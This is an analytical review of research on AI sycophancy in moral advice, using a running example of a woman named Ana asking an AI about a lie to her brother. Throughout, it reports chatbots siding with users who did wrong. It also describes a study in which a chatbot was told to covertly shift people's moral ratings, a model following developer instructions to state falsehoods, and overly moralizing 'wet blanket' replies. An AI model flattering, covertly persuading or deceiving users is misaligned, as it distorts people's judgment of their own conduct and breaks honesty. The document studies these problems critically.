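A moral conviction is an attitude a person holds as a matter of right and wrong, not of preference. Someone who thinks torture is wrong in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong has little reason to reconsider just because other people disagree. Convictions are also part of how people see themselves. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues cite findings that a dramatic change in someone's moral preferences, more than a change in looks or mental ability, leads others to say that the person's "true self" has changed. They also report that moral judgments don't shift when people are drunk or when experimenters manipulate their emotions.

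Some experiments support this view. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, compared how much people conformed when judging violations of moral norms, social norms and decency. They conformed least on moral norms, but still conformed. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) made a rarer comparison, between moral and factual judgments under the same pressure. Their 132 preschoolers saw two other children give wrong answers about moral rules, social conventions and the lengths of lines. The preschoolers conformed on all three, and most on conventions. If adults are similar, they conform less on moral questions than on conventions, but not clearly less than on facts.

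Even a firm conviction may not help Ana judge this particular case. She can be certain that lying to family is wrong and still let the AI persuade her that the principle doesn't apply because this excuse was a kindness. Conviction also only helps people resist views they don't already hold, so it wouldn't protect someone who is convinced she behaved well from an AI that agrees with her.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

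In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger in front of it. Most people approve of using the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were in favor of the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and asked for the participant's own judgment.

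Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge version with 1,269 Americans. This time, some participants saw only the recommendation, with the reasons removed. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Experiment | Named source | Reasons given | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
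|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| 2023 paper | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| 2025 paper | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| 2025 paper | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| 2025 paper | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| 2025 paper | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

People found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they followed it no more often. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that people decide afterwards that it was convincing. If so, "you did nothing wrong" without any reasons might influence Ana's verdict as much as the AI's three excuses. The excuses could still make her more confident in that verdict, as explanations did with factual questions, but this experiment recorded only yes-or-no answers, not how confident people were.

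The size of these effects is uncertain. In the 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the advice and its source. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it. If the advice had no effect on the people left out, the 38-point gap for ChatGPT would shrink to about 16 points. Neither experiment had a group without advice, so we can't tell which of the two recommendations influenced people.

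Krügel and colleagues also concluded that people underestimate how much advice influences them, partly because 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. That figure is plausible by itself. A 38-point gap between the two groups means that at least 38% of people would answer differently depending on the advice. Each of them would already agree with one of the two recommendations, so the advice could have changed as few as 19% of answers on average, close to the 20% who admitted a change. The better evidence is that when people guessed what they would have said without advice, their guesses still leaned toward the advice they had received. If they could have set it aside, the guesses in the two groups would have matched.

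Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a comparison group of 111 Japanese adults who received no advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of using the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge. Advice changed judgments about the switch but had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing, where Krügel and colleagues had found large effects. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome a strong negative feeling, perhaps especially in Japan. This is some evidence that firm moral reactions resist advice, although the comparison group answered a separate survey that included several other tasks.

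The advice in the trolley experiments is out of date. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, and its answers have kept changing since. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) required a yes or no answer 1,000 times from each of two 2024 models. GPT-4o never approved of pushing the stranger, and o1-mini approved 40% of the time. The trolley experiments are still evidence of how people respond to a written verdict, whatever a current AI would advise.

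### Conversations that change moral ratings

Reading a transcript only weakly approximates talking to an AI. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from outcomes. Their judgments shifted toward the approach it took. The two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in how much they relied on rules and 0.98 in how much they relied on outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

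Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied shorter conversations. The 53 young adults in the final sample, all from the University of Hong Kong, read about acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change their rating. If they had rated the act above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses, such as pressure on the person, and if they had rated it below 5, the chatbot brought up harm. The researchers instructed it to hide what it was doing. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot discussed topics like cats and dogs.

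| Chatbot | People | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral | Same 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The immediate change is fairly convincing, since five minutes of small talk changed almost nothing. The table doesn't support Teng and colleagues' claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks, because ratings fell by a further 0.17 points after both the lenient and the neutral chats.

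Whether the effect fully lasted is also unclear. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer again (regression to the mean). To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at neutral rounds where people had started above 5. Those ratings didn't fall right after the chat, but they did fall over the next two weeks, significantly more than the ratings the chatbot had already lowered. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed.

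The chats had little effect on people's judgments about punishment. A combined measure showed a small shift immediately afterwards, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Arguments for leniency didn't significantly reduce the punishment people wanted, and arguments for strictness increased it only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

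Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but someone could notice it and still like the chatbot. Participants also judged other people's acts, so they had no motive to clear themselves.

### Persuasion and confirmation

The chatbot in Hong Kong argued against whatever the participant had just said, which is almost the opposite of what an agreeable AI does. Its success shows that people move away from their position when a chatbot argues against it, but it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot agrees with them.

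Persuasion and confirmation need separate experiments. Researchers can measure persuasion by how far people's answers move, but confirmation leaves answers unchanged, so they have to measure confidence instead. The trolley experiments mixed the two. In Ikeda's comparison group, more than three quarters of people already opposed pushing the stranger, so advice not to push would have confirmed what most of them thought. Those people would have answered "no" with or without the advice, and a yes-or-no question can't show whether it made them surer.

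The AI's reply contradicted what Ana believed but confirmed what she hoped. For people like her, the persuasion experiments are the better guide, though we should also expect a welcome conclusion to be easier to accept. The experiments on agreement and confidence are more relevant to someone who was always sure that the lie was fine.

### Predictions for moral advice

The average weight of 0.39 probably won't carry over, because it comes mostly from numerical estimates in which nobody had a stake. The following predictions don't depend on it, and experiments with people's own real conflicts could prove each of them wrong:

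1. **People who think they were in the wrong will feel more in the right after an agreeable AI clears them.** This is false if their perceived rightness rises no more than it does after a neutral AI.
2. **People who already think they were in the right will keep that view and become surer of it.** This is false if their confidence rises no more than it does among people who simply answer twice.
3. **A reply that clears people will move them further than an equally forceful reply that blames them.** This is false if the two replies produce equal shifts in people whose first ratings are equally far from what the reply recommends.
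4. **Reminding people that the AI has heard only one side will leave most of the effect in place.** This is false if the reminder removes more than half of the rise in confidence.
5. **A reply that discusses only whether the person was right will change perceived rightness more than repair intention.** This is the least secure prediction, because it relies on the punishment ratings of 53 people judging strangers. It is false if repair intention falls by as many standard deviations as perceived rightness rises.

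## How often AI systems side with the person who asks

How much these effects matter outside the laboratory depends on how often AI models tell people like Ana that they did nothing wrong. In their first study, Cheng and colleagues sent 11,587 prompts to 11 AI models between March and August 2025. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

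### Eleven models and three kinds of prompt

The first set of prompts was 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice, each already answered by a person in either a top-voted Reddit comment or a professional advice columnist's reply. The second was the 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong. The third was 6,560 sentences in which people described something harmful they had done or might do, such as pretending that late documents had been sent earlier and returned in the mail.

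For the first and third sets, GPT-4o sorted every reply into one of four groups. A reply could openly approve of what the person had done, openly disapprove, approve implicitly (for instance by helping with a plan without commenting on it) or be neutral. The main measure uses only the first two groups:

action endorsement rate = open approvals / (open approvals + open disapprovals)

Cheng and colleagues left out the other two groups because human checkers couldn't reliably tell them apart. Two checkers agreed on only 49% of replies when choosing among all four groups, but on 84% when choosing between open approval and open disapproval. The drawback is that this excludes most replies. For example, if an AI helped Ana word a cheerful text to her brother and never mentioned the lie, her conversation wouldn't count.

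The published counts also show what share of all replies fell into each group. The rows for AI average the 11 models, so their last column differs slightly from what the other columns would give:

| Replies | Openly approve | Openly disapprove | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on general advice | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| AI, on general advice | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |
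| AI, on harmful acts | 10% | 12% | 77% | 47% |

On general advice, AI models openly approved about twice as often as people did. The difference in disapproval was larger: people told the person asking that they were wrong in about one in five replies, and the models did so in about one in thirty. An endorsement rate of 87% therefore means that when a model takes a side, it nearly always takes the user's, not that it praises nearly everyone.

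The human figure of 39% may be low. Top-voted comments and newspaper columns come from strangers writing for an audience that may like a blunt verdict. Ana would otherwise have asked her friends, who would probably be gentler with her.

Cheng and colleagues write that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is in percentage points. A rate 49% higher than the human rate of 39% would be 58%, and even the least approving model had a rate of 77%. Their chart also labels each model's bar with its distance from the human rate, and those distances average 48. In relative terms, the models' rate was 2.2 times the human rate, or more than 120% higher. The 49 is probably the average of the results for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). If so, the calculation uses a human rate of zero for harmful acts, although the study reports no human replies to those prompts.

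The models had to answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict, and they found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which the crowd had found the writer at fault. Any disagreement with the crowd counts as siding with the writer, so even a careful, independent judge would score above zero.

Two checks support the result. When the models could reply freely and GPT-4o sorted the replies as before, the rate was 56%. Cheng and colleagues also report that the finding holds when they replace Reddit's verdicts with those of paid online workers. Neither check accounts for the fact that a model answering at random would clear half of the writers. To show that a model favors the person asking, researchers also need to know how it responds when the other party asks.

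The approval rate for harmful acts was 47% overall, but it ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates count only the small share of replies that took a side. GPT-5 took a side in only 8% of cases, so its rate of 57% means that it openly approved in about 4% of all its replies.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic used an automatic grader to look for sycophantic behavior in a sample of about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The grader found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the sample, so they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic ones.

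Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback adds only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate for relationships (0.06 × 9 points). Most of the gap between relationships and other areas must have another cause, perhaps the one-sided stories themselves or a stronger effect of pushback in this area.

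Anthropic then used the patterns it had found to create practice conversations for training its next models. In a stress test, one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model the first part as though it had written those replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. This is harder than normal use because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. The result can't be converted into a rate for ordinary conversations, such as 12.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic also notes that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

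### Why 87% and 9% can both be right

The two studies counted different things, so their results can look very different even for the same conversations. Suppose an AI answers 100 people. It openly approves of what 20 of them did, openly disapproves of what 3 did, and gives the other 77 information or practical help. Its action endorsement rate is 20 / 23, or 87%. If 11 of the 20 had behaved well, a grader looking for undeserved approval would find it in 9 of the 100 conversations, or 9%.

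Cheng and colleagues also scored single replies, many of them to prompts selected because the person had done something wrong, while Anthropic scored whole conversations with whoever was using Claude. Anthropic's grader was a Claude model, and if it shares the blind spots of the model it grades, it will miss some of the sycophancy. Claude's models had also changed between the two studies.

Neither headline figure is a good estimate for someone in Ana's position. She is asking about a relationship, so Anthropic's 25% fits her case better than its 9%. She has also done something many people would call wrong, so she is more like the Reddit writers, whom the models judged not at fault about half the time.

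### Tests of newer models

Cheng and several of the same colleagues also built ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social sycophancy. It gives a model four scores:

- **Validation** is how often the reply affirms the user's feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness** is how often it suggests instead of telling the user what to do.
- **Framing** is how often it accepts the way the user has described the problem.
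- **Moral sycophancy** is how often the model clears both sides of the same conflict.

For the last score, researchers take a Reddit post whose writer the crowd judged not at fault and retell the story from the other party's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed evening with colleagues. A model that finds each of them not at fault has sided with whoever was speaking. If Ana's brother asked such a model about the missed dinner, it would tell him that he was in the right too.

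Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT on four models in April and May 2026. They tested each model in its consumer app and through the developer interface, which programmers and most researchers use to connect to the model directly. The table gives the rate in the app, then the rate through the developer interface in brackets. For the first three scores, the crowd had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

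| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Clears both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% (96%) | 92% (75%) | 93% (63%) | 45% (20%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% (82%) | 64% (33%) | 60% (45%) | 38% (22%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% (74%) | 61% (39%) | 59% (63%) | 21% (11%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% (89%) | 46% (40%) | 63% (62%) | 43% (82%) |

The first three columns call for some caution. A reply can validate Ana's feelings ("it's natural to feel torn") and still tell her that the lie was wrong. Under the scoring instructions for indirectness, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reproduces, phrases like "You might want to try" count as sycophantic, although many good advisors talk that way. GPT-4o did the scoring, and in a sample of 100 replies it marked 53% as accepting the user's framing, while two human raters marked 31% and 36%.

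The last column needs no such judgment, because the model gives a verdict on each version. It also accounts for random answers, since a model that tossed a coin would clear both sides in 25% of pairs. Three of the four apps did so more often than that. Clearing both sides isn't always flattery, though, because an honest reader who saw one version at a time might do the same. The measure would also give its best score, zero, to a model that blamed everyone.

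For three of the four models, the app was more sycophantic overall than the developer interface. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on developer interfaces, so published rates may often understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter. This doesn't hold for every product, since DeepSeek's app cleared both sides about half as often as its developer interface did. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony might explain DeepSeek's result, but that seems doubtful because the same company made both versions.

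The wording of test prompts may also make the measured rates too low. *SyPS* (2026) points out that real users often sound confident or upset, or make clear that they want support, and that tests with one neutral prompt miss how models respond to these cues. Anthropic's finding on pushback suggests the same.

No independent test of this kind seems to cover models released since July 2026, so the evidence on them is thinner. Anthropic reported on June 30 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the table. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Training a model to agree less may therefore make it scold more, which wouldn't help Ana judge her lie any better.

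According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September, Mythos 5.1 followed developers' instructions to state falsehoods that seemed fairly harmless more often than recent Claude models did. This involves obeying a developer rather than agreeing with a user, but it would matter to anyone using an app whose makers want it to flatter.

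The longer trend is also uncertain. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian-language news report from November, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of them had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including sycophancy. This could be true alongside Anthropic's improvements, since one company's models can get better while the field as a whole gets worse. The best current estimate for moral conflicts is still from spring 2026, when popular apps cleared both sides in about 20% to 45% of cases.

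### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation is that companies train models on people's ratings. After a model has learned to write, raters compare pairs of its replies, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. Even with that slight preference, a model trained to get the best possible ratings would do best by agreeing every time. Raters also don't know the people a user describes, and they give their ratings before anyone finds out how the advice turned out.

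In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated replies that took their side about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that didn't. The researchers add that companies have little reason to discourage AI systems from siding with users, because it brings users back.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The models learned to imitate example conversations before they learned from preferences. Most of their sycophancy was already present before they learned from preferences, which suggests that ratings are not the main cause. On ELEPHANT, the three models averaged 47% before they learned from example conversations, 78% afterwards and 79% after they also learned from preferences. Across ELEPHANT and two other tests, learning from preferences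 raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

Ratings may still contribute to sycophancy. In the preference data Yang and colleagues examined, the preferred replies activated a pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly, on average, than the rejected ones did. Ratings could also have had an indirect effect, because larger AI models that had already learned from preferences wrote many of the example conversations. The results for three small models may not hold for the much larger ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

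## How AI agreement changes people's view of their conduct and character

People whose AI takes their side in a conflict think better of their own behavior than people whose AI criticizes them. Cheng and colleagues found this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, two about imagined conflicts and one about real ones. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the agreement and how much from the criticism.

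### Imagined and real conflicts

For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues chose four Reddit posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. In one, the writer shares news of a pregnancy at a brother's Christmas gathering, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant imagined being one of the writers and read one AI reply.

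The agreeable reply was GPT-4o's own. In the pregnancy case, it called sharing the news natural and said the writer "should not feel guilty". For the disapproving reply, the researchers had GPT-4o restate the Reddit commenter's arguments in its usual style. That reply called the writer's actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity was partly why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family.

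Participants then wrote a message to the other person and rated their perceived rightness and repair intention from 1 to 7.

For the third experiment, the researchers looked for people who had been through something "very similar" to one of four everyday conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. About half of the 1,713 people they recruited qualified. The final 800 described their own conflict to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the AI to treat what each person had done either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

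| | Imagined, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined, source label varied (801 people) | Real (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness after disapproving AI | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Perceived rightness after agreeable AI | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| *Difference* | *+2.04 (d = 1.3)* | *+1.53 (d = 0.9)* | *+1.04 (d = 0.6)* |
| Repair intention after disapproving AI | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Repair intention after agreeable AI | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
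| *Difference* | *−1.45 (d = 0.9)* | *−1.03 (d = 0.6)* | *−0.49 (d = 0.3)* |

The group averages are approximate because they are calculated from the published differences and percentages. For example, a rise of 1.04 points was an increase of about 25%, so the disapproving group must have averaged about 4.2. The values of *d* are calculated from the published margins of error.

People with the agreeable AI rated themselves at about 5.2 in every experiment. The effect on perceived rightness was smaller for real conflicts mainly because people with the disapproving AI rated themselves higher. After eight rounds with an AI that treated their conduct as morally unacceptable, they still rated themselves just above the midpoint of 4. People may resist blame more when the conduct is really theirs. But they also had better grounds for defending themselves in the real conflicts, because Cheng and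 colleagues had picked mild, ambiguous situations for those, whereas a crowd had condemned the writers in the imagined ones.

In all three experiments, the AI's stance changed how right people thought they were more than it changed their intention to make amends. This fits the prediction that a reply about whether someone was right will affect that judgment more than the wish to make amends. The chats about real conflicts tested this fairly because neither AI was supposed to suggest an action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked.

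"Repair intention" is a slightly misleading name for what Cheng and colleagues measured, because participants rated only statements about what they *should* do, such as "I should apologize for what happened". Their ratings are closer to a sense of duty than to a plan. Ana could agree completely that she should apologize to her brother and still not call him. Even after using the agreeable AI, people with real conflicts averaged 4.4, so they still leaned toward thinking they should do something.

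Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote messages, and 75% of those written after the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the agreeable one. Writing an apology is closer to behavior than rating a statement, but nobody sent these messages, and the people they addressed were fictional. Participants were asked to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong", which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read. They also wrote the message before giving their ratings. Heath and Gonzalez found that building a case makes people more confident, so writing the message may have enlarged the effect on perceived rightness.

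### Tone, labels and trust

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", and half were impersonal. In the second, all the replies were impersonal, and the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written them. Neither difference detectably affected perceived rightness or repair intention.

When the AI's replies were impersonal, agreement raised perceived rightness by about 2 points. A friendly tone could plausibly have lowered that effect by as much as 0.5 points or raised it by as much as 0.4. An AI company therefore couldn't expect to solve the problem by making its product sound less friendly.

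When people believed a person had written the replies, they trusted the replies more and rated them higher, but the replies didn't influence them more. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may therefore make them more skeptical without protecting them from its influence.

Agreement itself also increased trust. In the first and third experiments, people rated the agreeable AI's competence 6% to 8% higher than the disapproving one's and its integrity 6% to 9% higher. They were also about 13% more inclined to use it again. The agreeable AI's lead in integrity was 0.61 points when the replies were impersonal, but close to zero when they were friendly. People apparently can trust a critical AI's integrity as much as an agreeable one's if its tone is friendly, although the plausible range for this effect of tone only just excluded zero.

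Agreement had larger effects on people who considered the advisor objective. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that seeming objective makes sycophancy more harmful. But people could judge the advisor only after reading its reply, so some may have considered it objective because it had already convinced them. In the chats about real conflicts, 7% of people described the agreeable AI as objective or unbiased unprompted, and 8% described the disapproving AI that way. Too few people said this to show what the others thought, but there is no sign that people found the agreeable AI more biased.

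The effects on conduct didn't depend much on who the participants were. Agreement affected people with positive attitudes to AI more strongly in the first experiment, but not when the conflicts were real. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their participants were all English speakers in the United States, so this conclusion goes further than the evidence, but nothing in the results suggests that only gullible or vulnerable people are affected.

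### The other person's side

Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreeable replies make people less willing to repair a conflict because the replies keep people's attention on themselves. In the chats about real conflicts, fewer than 10% of the agreeable AI's replies mentioned how the other person might see things. The disapproving AI did this much more often. By this account, Ana would feel more inclined to apologize if the AI had mentioned that her brother may have spent his birthday worrying about her health.

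It is plausible that leaving out the other person's view changed people's minds, but the evidence is indirect, because the counts only describe what the two AIs wrote. An AI can hardly argue that someone behaved badly without mentioning the person they hurt, so the two AIs differed both in their verdicts and in how much they discussed the other person's view. To separate the two effects, researchers would need an AI that sides with the user but also explains how the other person probably feels.

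One of the imagined conflicts comes close to this. The agreeable reply about the pregnancy mentioned the sister-in-law and called it normal for her to be upset, yet agreement had larger effects in the imagined conflicts than in the real ones. That reply was one of four and had only one sentence about her feelings, but the result suggests that leaving out the other person isn't the whole explanation.

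### How much of the effect is criticism

The main weakness of all three experiments is that they compared an agreeable AI only with a disapproving one. For real conflicts, the two groups differed by about 1 point in perceived rightness. Agreement may have raised ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both. If people who had talked to no AI would have rated themselves 4.2, the whole difference came from agreement, whereas a rating of 5.2 would mean it all came from criticism. We can't tell which happened, because the experiments had no such group and participants didn't rate themselves before the chat.

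The word "distort", which Cheng and colleagues use for what agreement does to judgment, has the same problem. In the imagined conflicts, the crowd's verdict offers a standard, and the agreeable AI left people further from it. The real conflicts had no such standard. The disapproving AI was instructed to condemn whatever the user had done, so it must have condemned some people who had behaved perfectly well. If those people came away thinking they had been in the wrong, the disapproving AI, not the agreeable one, distorted their judgment.

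The agreeable AI was realistic, but the disapproving one resembled no ordinary product. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both models approved of users' actions about as often as the agreeable AI did, or slightly less often. The experiments therefore compare something like the chatbots of 2025 with a relentlessly critical AI that few people would encounter.

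Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no neutral group and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is plausible, since if Ana confesses a lie and the AI just helps her plan a belated birthday present, she may well conclude that the lie wasn't serious. But that is a reason to include a neutral group and add another that discusses something else or talks to no AI. It would be useful to know whether neutral replies reassure people, because most AI replies to requests for advice neither openly approve nor disapprove.

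Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a neutral AI as their main comparison to isolate the effect of active agreement. Because language models lean toward agreement even without instructions, the researchers produced the neutral replies in two steps. GPT-4o wrote a reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. The final replies were meant to be impartial and present several perspectives.

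People could tell this carefully built neutral AI from an agreeable one, even if they still read some approval into it. 391 people discussed a personal situation with one or the other. Those with the agreeable AI felt that it validated them and recognized their strengths considerably more (*d* = 0.73). They also rated it higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (*d* = 0.39).

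In a separate study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an AI's agreement changes how people see the other party to a conflict. After a single conversation, people who talked to the agreeable AI didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral AI, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective. The study was large enough to detect a small difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. For comparison, an agreeable AI and a disapproving one led to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations in how right people thought they were in real conflicts.

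People took the other person's perspective equally well after talking to the neutral AI, which was instructed to present several perspectives, and the agreeable AI, which was instructed to support the user's. This counts against the idea that agreeable replies work by hiding the other person's side. It also makes it more likely that the disapproving AI caused much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

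It doesn't prove this, because the two teams asked about different things. People can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. Ana could decide that her lie was harmless without thinking that her brother had done anything wrong, so her perceived rightness would rise while her blame of him stayed at zero. Someone who argued with a housemate is more likely to think that one of them must be at fault. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of perceived rightness after an agreeable AI, a neutral AI and no AI at all, for people's own conflicts. For now, the safest conclusion is that an AI's verdict changes how people judge their conduct, by up to a point on a seven-point scale for real conflicts, and that we don't know how much of the change is due to agreement.

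An agreeable AI could do harm by failing to criticize, even if only criticism changed how people see their conduct and character. How much harm it would do depends on whom they would have asked instead.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but objects that popular online comments and expert replies may not resemble real social life, where people are often sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their response to the letter, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is perfect, because people use AI as an advisor, an editor and an assistant, among other things. They say they chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an AI to be a neutral outsider. They leave open whether friends would respond more like the AI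 or less like it.

Meng's objection is mostly about the measurements of how often AI takes the user's side, but it also applies to the harm. If Ana's best friend would have told her the same comforting things, asking the AI instead made little difference to her. In the second experiment, the same words had about the same influence whether people thought they came from a person or an AI. So an agreeable AI would do extra harm only to the extent that it agrees with her more often than her friend would, or that she consults it more often.

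According to Simanaitis, Meng also warns that less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues reply that they had separated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style and that the style didn't explain the effects. This answers only part of the worry, because even the impersonal agreeable reply about the pregnancy called the writer's wish to share the news understandable, so it accepted the writer's feelings as well as approving of what the writer did. The experiments didn't test an impersonal reply that accepted someone's feelings but not what they did. The friendly disapproving replies came closest to that.

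### Certainty and self-ratings

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide better-controlled evidence that agreement itself has an effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they report three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes how the experiments worked in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

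In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with an agreeable, challenging or default version, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty in that position before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

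This design avoids the main problem with the experiments on conflicts. The ratings taken before the conversation show where people started, and the group that talked about pets shows how ratings change when the AI doesn't discuss the issue. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging AI made them less so. Agreement and criticism can therefore each change people's attitudes, at least on political issues.

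The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which agreeable AI usually provides together. Some versions of the AI gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's position, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results didn't depend on one model. One-sided facts mainly drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly drove how much they enjoyed the conversation.

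This matches two other findings. In Batista and Griffiths's number task, the AI's choice of examples seemed to do more harm than its praise, and in the imagined conflicts, a friendly tone made no detectable difference to people's judgments. These results suggest that a reply's content makes people surer, while its warmth makes them like it. If so, a company that removed the flattery but kept the selective arguments would make its product less enjoyable and still leave people too certain.

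One-sided facts have no obvious counterpart in a case like Ana's. An AI can bring statistics and studies to a debate about gun control, but its only information about her brother comes from her. It can only pick out the parts of her story that favor her, such as the demands of her job, and add general claims, such as that white lies often spare people's feelings. She could have thought of most of these reasons herself, so the effect on her certainty may be smaller than for a political question, although hearing her own excuses from another source could make them seem more respectable.

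Rathje and colleagues also found that people who had talked to an agreeable AI were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits, such as intelligence and empathy. They had discussed politics, not their own character, so support for their political opinions seems to have raised their opinion of themselves. An AI that directly praises someone's conduct might have a larger effect.

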